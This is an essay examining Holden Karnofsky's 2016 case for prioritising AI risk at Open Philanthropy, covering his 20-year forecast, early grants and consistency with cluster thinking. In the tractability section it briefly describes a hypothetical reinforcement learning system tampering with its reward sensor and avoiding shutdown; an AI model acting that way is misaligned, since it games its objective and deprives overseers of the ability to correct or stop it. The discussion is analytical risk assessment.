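- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its total wages.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, became advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

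He thought anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, though neither strictly implied the other. "Transformative AI" is a broader term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", which require a machine to match or exceed people at nearly everything. A system that greatly sped up science could be transformative even if it lacked many human abilities. This breadth gives the forecast more ways to come true. AI could also meet the condition about jobs before the economy had changed much, because that condition concerns what AI can do.

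### The 20-year forecast

Karnofsky estimated "with moderate robustness" that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of being developed within 20 years, and "with high robustness" that the chance was at least 1%. He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would produce a figure of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce at least 1%. Without this view, he would probably still have made AI a focus area, but not such a high priority.

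Karnofsky first looked at surveys. The one he found most useful, published by Müller and Bostrom in 2014, asked researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median year given for a 10% chance of this was 2024, and the mean was 2034. He had serious doubts about such surveys because most respondents seemed to be guessing on the spot. The dates could also be too early if enthusiasts were more likely to answer, or too late if respondents overlooked how fast the field was growing. He didn't find trends in computing power very informative either.

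He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three other early-career researchers were compiling a list of "core open problems", types of human reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. The main question was whether solving these problems would take a great many specialized insights or a few general ones. Recent results made the second more credible. In a major image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. One deep-learning system reached roughly human performance on many Atari games without being tuned for each game, and another, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five.

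Karnofsky thought that deep learning, perhaps with one to three further breakthroughs of similar generality, might be enough. The list of open problems was not clearly long, and none of them clearly required decades of trial and error. Together, the group's opinions pointed to a probability of 10% or more. But readers could not check this evidence, the most important for the forecast, because the list was unpublished. The three main advisors were also close friends of Karnofsky's and, as he acknowledged, not a representative sample of researchers. He did not expect the post to convince outsiders.

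Some people told Karnofsky to discount such forecasts heavily because AI researchers had raised false hopes before. He agreed that researchers had been too optimistic in at least one period, and thought there was a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed them. But a review by his colleague Luke Muehlhauser suggested that researchers had been fairly careful since the 1970s, so Karnofsky applied some discount, but not an extreme one.

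He took a similar view of the objection that such a dramatic claim needs exceptional proof. The agricultural and industrial revolutions had both happened within the past 10,000 years, the second within the past 300, so another such change would have precedent. This record alone is not enough to support the forecast. Two transitions in 10,000 years suggest a chance of about 0.4% in any 20-year period, and one in 300 years suggests about 7%, so reaching 10% requires evidence about AI in particular.

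He also explained why he did not consider this a Pascal's mugging. Being unable to prove that a probability is very low, he wrote, does not make it reasonably high. His own figure came from an investigation, and he would have gone much lower if the open problems had looked more numerous and varied, or if his advisors had given lower odds. He also thought he could tell 10% from smaller probabilities. For example, he gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. His point that he knew of no solid justification for a figure below 10% is weaker, because that alone is no reason to choose 10%.

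### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

In the second May post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky applied Open Philanthropy's three criteria. He expected AI to be good for the world on balance, but he saw two kinds of risk that could lead to global catastrophes.

One risk was misuse. If AI sped up the development of some enormously powerful technology, authoritarian rulers or terrorists could use it to do nearly limitless and perhaps permanent damage. Another was an accident caused by a system pursuing the wrong goal. A programmer may specify a different goal from the one they intended, or a system may fail to notice that its circumstances have changed. Testing might not reveal the problem, because some harmful behavior would appear only in complicated real-world situations. Developers racing each other might also take too few precautions. Karnofsky's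 rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, since people would work to prevent one, but that it might be likely enough to matter given the stakes. He gave less priority to job losses and inequality, which he expected to develop more gradually and to attract more attention from others.

Karnofsky concluded that AI was an outlier in importance. He thought the stakes were so much higher than in any US policy issue Open Philanthropy had explored that they more than made up for a discount such as a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years". To make up for a 10% chance, the stakes need only be more than ten times as high. But the 10% covers only the arrival of transformative AI. The value of a grant also depends on how likely such AI is to cause a catastrophe and how much the grant would reduce that likelihood, and Karnofsky gave no figures for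 either. If transformative AI, once it arrived, had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy's work had a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing that catastrophe, the overall chance that the work would prevent a catastrophe would be 1 in 100,000.

Karnofsky considered these risks neglected because few people in the large and growing field of AI were working on them. Most of the organizations that were had ties to effective altruism and employed few people with much experience in mainstream AI research. Elon Musk, the main private funder of such work, was by then concentrating on OpenAI, a new nonprofit AI laboratory. Karnofsky wanted top AI researchers to take leading roles in the work, and more policy institutions to plan for misuse.

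Karnofsky's biggest reservation had long been tractability. He had thought transformative AI would be so unlike existing systems that early technical work would probably be irrelevant. The 20-year forecast weakened this argument, because AI that arrived soon was more likely to resemble existing systems. He had also learned of specific problems researchers could start on. For example, a capable enough reinforcement learning system might tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, so that it always showed the maximum, and then avoid being shut down. It would have solved the problem as specified without doing what anyone wanted. The challenge is to design a system that pursues the real goal even though it can observe that goal only indirectly.

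Karnofsky thought funders could support careful policy analysis on misuse, but he worried that drawing attention to the subject would encourage premature regulation. He also hoped grants would bring more technically trained people into the field, who might be useful later even if their first projects were not. He called tractability overall only "reasonable", and relied on importance and neglectedness to compensate.

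### What researchers told him

Karnofsky and his colleagues also sought out AI researchers they didn't know well, especially those likely to be critical. They had requested 35 conversations and held 25 by the time of the post. About three-quarters of these were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were with students or junior researchers.

They met fewer strong skeptics than they expected. Most who had opinions seemed broadly supportive, though not necessarily of everything in the plan. But a few prominent researchers who might have been highly skeptical declined to talk, so the 25 probably gave too favorable a picture. Researchers may also be polite to a foundation that is about to fund their field. Most of the 25 had spent little time on the subject, which fits Karnofsky's belief that no established field had the relevant expertise but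 also makes their support weaker evidence. He said the conversations had made him only slightly more positive, which seems about right.

He ended the post by listing his remaining doubts. The forecast was highly debatable, and his advisors and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing each other's views. AI laboratories might deal with the risks without outside help, catastrophic accidents might be easy to prevent, and planning for such a distant technology might be futile. Publicity could also do harm by encouraging exaggerated media coverage.

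### Staff time and the first grants

Open Philanthropy initially committed mainly senior staff time, which was scarcer there than money. According to its *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Daniel Dewey would work on AI full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead would each give it significant time. The plan set a target of at least $10 million in grants for each of three other causes, but no such target for AI. Karnofsky promised a formal review after about a year.

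In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky reported about $11 million in AI grants, out of more than $100 million in total, compared with about $21 million for biosecurity and about $20 million for criminal justice reform. He still considered AI highly promising and kept the staff working on it, but could not yet point to any tangible impact. He also said the work had not displaced any other top priority, although the 2016 plan had listed AI work as one reason for not setting a goal in scientific research.

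The table includes one grant from before the decision and one from just after the first year. Open Philanthropy counted the Future of Humanity Institute grant in its 2016 total, but its *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) gives March 2017 as the award date.

| Recipient | Amount | Awarded or announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | August 2015 |
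| MIRI | $500,000 | August 2016 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | August 2016 |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million | 2016 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | $1,995,425 | March 2017 |
| OpenAI | $30 million over three years | March 2017 |

The Berkeley grant paid for a new academic center led by Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy hoped the center would make it easier for researchers to enter the field and would help establish safety as a normal part of AI research. Staff recorded a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisors.

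MIRI got much less than it could have used. Several technical advisors and eight outside academics reviewed its recent work, and Open Philanthropy compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, but still gave $500,000, partly because its assessment might be wrong and partly because MIRI had described the value alignment problem in detail when few others had. The grant is an example of the hits-based approach, but it also shows that Open Philanthropy did not fund an organization generously just because it worked on an important problem.

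The OpenAI grant was nearly three times as large as all the 2016 AI grants combined, and it put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups working only on safety. Open Philanthropy was "willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact." The grant page also disclosed that two technical advisors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei had also helped produce the 20-year forecast. These ties make Karnofsky's worry about an echo chamber much more concrete, though they don't show that the grant was a mistake.

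### The forecast after ten years

The 20-year window runs to 2036. By late 2026, AI had not brought about a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, but it had advanced very quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks how long a software task can be, measured by the time it takes a human, for a system to complete it half the time. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that this measure seemed to be rising faster, and that METR was struggling to continue it because AI systems were becoming too capable for its tasks. Software is only part of the work covered by Karnofsky's condition about jobs, but these systems are built with deep learning, the approach he thought might prove general enough.

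Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 now looks cautious. It is also hard to prove wrong, because it is compatible with either outcome. A fairer test is whether he was right to take the possibility seriously when many people did not, and so far the evidence favors him. Berger admitted that people who expected advanced AI soon had predicted progress much better than he had. He now saw continued fast progress as the default, although he noted that such extrapolation can also drive bubbles.

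The evidence on tractability is more mixed. Berger at first doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. By early 2025, better AI systems had made safety easier to study by experiment, and the field mainly lacked money and people, not promising lines of research. Coefficient Giving raised its spending on technical safety research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Much of this research depends on systems that nobody had in 2016, so Karnofsky's earlier worry about starting too early was partly justified.

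His argument for building up the field has held up better. In 2019, the organization gave $250,000 to a student-run project that became MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows. MATS now trains several groups a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

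## Does the AI priority fit cluster thinking?

AI's rapid progress supports Karnofsky's forecast, but it doesn't show that he kept to his method, since people can break their own rules and still be right. Whether he kept to it depends on which of his earlier views one compares with the 2016 decision.

### Three claims about expected value

Karnofsky had taken a position on three claims that are easy to confuse:

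| Claim | His view in 2011–2014 | His view in 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A donor should aim for the highest expected value | Accepted | Accepted |
| A donor should fund whatever an explicit estimate ranks highest | Rejected | Rejected |
| A tiny probability of a vast payoff should settle a decision | Rejected | Rejected |

He kept his earlier position on each of them. In the April 2016 post on hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy named expected value as its goal but said it often couldn't quantify that value. The May posts distinguished the AI forecast from Pascal's mugging and gave no expected value for a dollar spent on AI risk.

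Cluster thinking limits the influence of any uncertain argument, including one about a 10% chance, so the AI priority could still conflict with it.

### An exchange on LessWrong

A debate from 2013 helps show how widely the earlier cautions applied. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas 2013), a LessWrong post that MIRI paid for, replied to Karnofsky's two 2011 posts. Kaas argued that adjusting for a prior could make good existential risk charities look poor only if the prior treated their claimed returns as almost impossible. In one of Karnofsky's examples, the prior makes a result ten standard deviations above average about 10²² times less likely than an average one.

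Kaas then treated AI risk research as an all-or-nothing bet. Anna Salamon had estimated in a talk that it saved about eight lives per dollar, or roughly 10 cents a life, while good international aid cost about $1,000 a life. Even if only people already alive counted, AI research would be the worse choice only if this estimate had less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Kaas thought the estimate was probably too high, but not by that much. He also pointed out that ordinary evidence can overcome a very low prior. The odds may be billions to one against a person you see in a foreign country being someone you know, yet you can recognize a friend there almost at once.

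Karnofsky replied that he agreed with the title of the post and always had. He held that a vast possible gain neither rules a charity out nor shows that it is a good one, and that the charity has to make a strong overall case that it is likely to have an impact. Beckstead added that GiveWell already counted global catastrophic risks among its priority causes. Kaas accepted that Karnofsky had explicitly opposed only "if there's even a chance" arguments.

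This is good evidence for consistency, because Karnofsky stated the position three years before he made AI a priority. But Kaas also quoted an earlier remark in which Karnofsky said his prior would lead him to substantially discount claims such as a "1% chance of saving the world." A 1% chance is far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, so he had once been skeptical of a wider range of claims than the reply suggests. Still, he said he would discount such claims, not refuse to consider them, and in 2016 he didn't claim that any grant had a 1% chance of saving the world.

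### Reasons to call the two consistent

The AI case did not need tiny probabilities. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a reply to the journalist Dylan Matthews, had said that the AI risk movement in general neither depended on arguments from tiny probabilities nor used them often. However, the chance that a particular grant would prevent a catastrophe was far below Karnofsky's 10%. Kaas's answer was that a single donation to medical research or a political campaign also has very little chance of changing the result, and nobody calls that a mugging. The worry applies when the whole effort is almost certain to be irrelevant, and Karnofsky didn't believe that about AI risk.

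Karnofsky still weighed expert opinion, as a cluster thinker would, but he gave it less weight on AI risk after concluding that hardly any experts had studied the question. In his 2014 GiveWell post, he had argued that an amateur stock trader should assume their own opinions are worthless, however convincing they seem, because so many skilled people are working on the same problem. Someone who knows a lot about a topic that few others have studied has less reason to defer. He had also written that people who investigate a chain of reasoning thoroughly may rely on it more. His team's investigation between 2014 and 2016 was the kind of work he had recommended.

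Several perspectives then favored prioritizing AI risk, including Karnofsky's own forecast, his technical advisors' opinions, the reception of *Superintelligence*, the small number of other funders and the history of philanthropy. He also graded the forecast for robustness. Cluster thinking requires this information because a bare "10%" doesn't show readers how much weight to give the figure.

### The rule for novel ideas

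The 2014 GiveWell post also contains an exception that suits the AI decision. Karnofsky used the term "novel ideas" for ideas that contradict conventional wisdom but have a compelling logic of their own. He expected most of them to be wrong as they stood but to contain some important insight. He said such an idea was worth betting on if the bet would help people test, improve and spread it without interfering with more promising bets on other novel ideas. This could make sense even when cluster thinking suggested that the idea's conclusions were false.

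His example was GiveWell itself. In 2006 and 2007 its estimates of the cost of saving a life were too optimistic, so donors who followed its recommendations did less good than the estimates implied. But their support brought attention to an organization that was improving quickly.

Much of the 2016 plan fits this rule. Open Philanthropy looked for critics, wanted to fund research on open technical problems and promised to review the work after a year. It is harder to tell whether AI displaced better options. Senior staff time was scarce, and Karnofsky wrote that he normally preferred causes that had grants ready to make and needed little staff time. AI risk had few such grants and needed a lot of time.

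The rule also justifies a smaller step than the one Karnofsky took. It allows a donor to make a bet, but the 2014 post recommends cluster thinking for choosing between causes. The post advises a large funder to support several causes at once, even if the assumptions that favor one contradict those that favor another. Adding AI risk to a list of causes fits this advice easily, but giving it more senior staff time than any other focus area needs a stronger argument.

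### What a cap does to the stakes

Karnofsky argued that the stakes of AI were high enough to make up for a 10% chance of relevance. Suppose AI work and work on a rival cause cost the same and are equally tractable, but the rival is certain to be relevant. With a 10% chance of relevance, AI work has the higher expected value if its stakes are more than 10 times the rival's. With a 1% chance, its stakes must be more than 100 times the rival's.

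Now suppose that other perspectives, such as track record and the quality of the available organizations, together favor the rival by a factor of 20. The table shows the resulting ratio of AI to the rival, with and without a cap on how much the stakes argument can favor AI. A ratio above 1 favors AI. All the numbers are invented.

| AI's stakes relative to the rival's | Chance of relevance | No cap | Cap of 100 | Cap of 10 |
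| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 times | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 times | 10% | 5,000 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1% | 500 | 5 | 0.5 |

Without a cap, stakes a million times as high decide the matter in AI's favor, whether the probability is 1% or 10%. AI loses at both probabilities with a cap of 10. If the other perspectives were neutral, though, AI would win in every row even with the lower cap. A cluster thinker can therefore put AI first, but needs to know how low the cap is and what the other perspectives imply.

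Karnofsky never gave a number for the cap. In his 2014 example, a low-certainty claim of a 100,000-fold advantage counts no more than a claim of a tenfold one, which suggests a cap of 10 or less for such arguments. He allowed better-supported arguments to count for more. The most natural way to reconcile his views is to suppose that two years of investigation had made the AI argument robust enough for a higher cap.

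However, Karnofsky's robustness grades covered only the arrival of transformative AI. He reported "very large differences of opinion" about the risk of catastrophic accidents and could imagine changing his own view significantly within a year. By his definition, a view that may soon change is not robust. His case didn't depend entirely on accidents, since misuse could also lead to catastrophe, but he gave no robustness grade for misuse either. He also called AI an outlier in importance "given that we are operating in an expected-value framework", which sounds much more like sequence thinking.

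In the comments on the 2014 GiveWell post, Shulman suggested that enormous gaps between causes often appear because people work out the largest possible benefits for one cause but not for its rivals. For example, they may count effects on future generations for only one of them. Better US policy could also affect future generations, so counting those effects for both causes might shrink AI's lead. Karnofsky agreed that comparing causes this way would bring them closer together but said it was hard to know by how much.

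### Weaker outside views

Hits-based giving gave less weight to some of the outside views that cluster thinking relies on. In 2014, Karnofsky had cited evidence that groups forecast better than individuals and that good forecasters imitate a group in their own thinking. In 2016, Open Philanthropy wanted as few people as possible to set strategy, because compromises among many people tend to be defensible but rarely have extraordinary results. It also set aside any principle that would "systematically discourage the biggest hits imaginable." This is close to the opposite of sandboxing, because it judges a principle partly by whether it leaves room for the largest possible payoff.

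Karnofsky replied that the variety could come from having many funders. He preferred a world in which individuals pursue ideas that excite them, and the better ideas attract support as they prove their value. This resembles his 2014 hope that other people would test and improve novel ideas. But this approach works best when there are many independent funders, and in 2016 Karnofsky knew of no large private funder of AI risk work besides Musk. Researchers could still criticize Open Philanthropy's choices, but few other donors could fund alternatives.

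Many of the perspectives that agreed about AI came from the same advisors and community, so they were not independent either. The formula in the 2014 supplement assumes that the models' errors are uncorrelated, as Karnofsky noted in an October update after a reader, Colin Rust, pointed it out. In the 2011 model, four independent estimates that agree can raise the adjusted value to 1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the four are equivalent to only 1.6 independent estimates and can raise it to about 0.63.

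Karnofsky knew about this danger and also consulted researchers he didn't know well. Valuing his friends' opinions gave him good reason to listen to them, but not to treat their agreement as several separate pieces of evidence.

In the September 2016 Open Philanthropy post, Karnofsky wrote that he had also become more willing to take simple, logical arguments with strange conclusions seriously. This weakens regression to normality, and it probably affected more than his choice of what to study, because he called his changes of mind a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI risk. But someone can take an argument seriously and still want further support before acting on it. Even in 2014, he wrote that most people regress to normality far too much, although he thought effective altruists did it too little.

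### Problems with cluster thinking itself

In the comments on the GiveWell post, Wiblin objected that cluster thinking can ignore scale. He imagined a charity that promotes space colonization and gets five out of five for potential impact because the solar system is so large, but still loses overall to a charity that helps people now. If scientists then discovered that the universe was 10²² times larger than anyone thought, the space charity would still lose by the same margin, because it already had full marks. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking improves typical results but fails in the cases where the most is at stake, which could make the average result worse. He also thought that pure sequence thinking was open to Pascal's mugging, and he didn't know anyone who favored using only one approach.

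Karnofsky didn't think the reaction to the discovery was necessarily wrong. He argued that cluster thinking does more than improve the typical result, since sequence thinking can recommend things that seem clearly irrational, such as a drunk person jumping from a height. To deal with scale, he suggested that some people explore causes that seem extremely important and strengthen the case for them, while others use cluster thinking to judge the results.

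Whether the reply works depends on what the donor is unsure about. A larger universe should raise the value of the work if the donor has a reasonably stable estimate of the charity's effect on colonization, but news about the universe's size doesn't help much if the donor has no usable estimate of whether there is an effect. In 2016 Karnofsky thought he had a fairly stable estimate for the arrival of transformative AI, so he had some reason to give weight to the stakes. The history of AI risk also resembles the division of labor he proposed, since Bostrom and MIRI developed the argument for years and Karnofsky acted on it once he thought the case was strong enough.

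Helen Toner, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, raised a different problem, that cluster thinking can look much like rationalizing. Someone who weighs many perspectives may give one weak reason for a view because it is hard to list all their reasons, and this resembles the way a person who is rationalizing produces a new argument whenever an old one fails. Beckstead was at least as concerned with catching this in himself as in others. If he had ten arguments for a view and a critic refuted one, he could always point to the other nine. He suggested that a good cluster thinker should re-examine the remaining arguments whenever one is seriously weakened.

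Karnofsky admitted that he often mistook each for the other. When he couldn't tell which it was, he gave the person's view an intermediate weight until he had learned more. He thought people could rationalize with sequence thinking too, but that critics could see its steps more easily.

Karnofsky's change of mind does fairly well on Beckstead's test. In 2012 he had relied on the silence of experts and on the idea of tool AI. When he lost confidence in those objections, he reconsidered the cause rather than just looking for new reasons to reject it. But he could also have described rejecting AI risk in 2016 as cluster thinking, citing its strangeness, the lack of a track record, his advisors' shared background and the disagreement about accidents. Without a rule for weighing such considerations, cluster thinking is compatible with either choice, so showing that the AI priority fits it is a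 fairly weak defense.

### What Open Philanthropy did next

Spending decisions are a better test because they show whether a large estimate dominated the budget. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (December 2016) described worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview that Open Philanthropy found highly plausible. He was deciding how much Good Ventures should give to GiveWell's top charities and how much it should save for later.

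He sketched a rough calculation in favor of saving. Any of four developments, such as transformative AI coming to look more clearly imminent, might reveal a much better use for billions of dollars. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 34%. If the money then did five times as much good as it would at GiveWell's top charities, saving it would have about 1.7 times the expected value of giving it to them, even if it did no good in the other 66% of cases.

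Karnofsky tentatively thought that saving the money had the higher expected value, but he still recommended giving $50 million to the top charities. Some people would have told him to estimate the chance that he was fundamentally misguided and include it in the calculation. He rejected this approach and preferred splitting the money to relying on his "unstable and non-robust expected-value estimates." He also felt a moral pull toward helping people through known, outstanding charities instead of saving nearly everything for speculative projects such as AI. He wasn't sure that his preference for a compromise was reasonable.

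This is cluster thinking applied to a budget, and probably the best evidence that Karnofsky hadn't abandoned the method. It was also a fairly easy test, because Open Philanthropy was spending less than its target and so, as he noted, this caution did little to limit its unconventional work. He also thought most of the arguments for worldview diversification didn't apply to these charities beyond the first $10–20 million, and he justified the rest mainly by his reluctance to cut conventional giving sharply.

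In EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, Karnofsky explained how one uncertain number could determine where all the money goes. If a chicken's experience matters 1% as much as a human's, the calculation puts all the money into farm animal welfare, but at 0.001% it all goes to humans. The number of people who might live in the future causes the same problem for work on existential risk, because whichever number he chose "ends up taking over the whole model."

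Karnofsky's solution was to divide the money into buckets with different assumptions. Staff might start with an equal split between, say, long-term and near-term work, then give more to the bucket they took more seriously. Within each bucket, they would compare grants by their estimated effects. For the long-term bucket, they had a very rough benchmark of $245 trillion per extinction prevented, or about $35,000 for each of 7 billion people. It was based on technology for developing vaccines and treatments quickly. Karnofsky called the analysis "very questionable", but staff could use it to judge whether an AI grant was better than spending the money on pandemic preparedness.

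The buckets limit the influence of astronomical stakes. These stakes can determine the choice among long-term grants, but they can't by themselves move money out of global health. This protects the other causes better than case-by-case judgment would, although the sizes of the buckets still depend on judgment.

Coefficient Giving still combines the two ideas. It aims to maximize expected value, and it divides its resources among several worldviews because questions about what matters most have no clear right answers. It uses a minimum expected return to decide whether to make a grant. It also says that uncertainty doesn't always mean the true value is lower than the estimate. Karnofsky similarly argued in the 2014 supplement that a shaky estimate should count for less, not that the probability behind it should automatically be lower.
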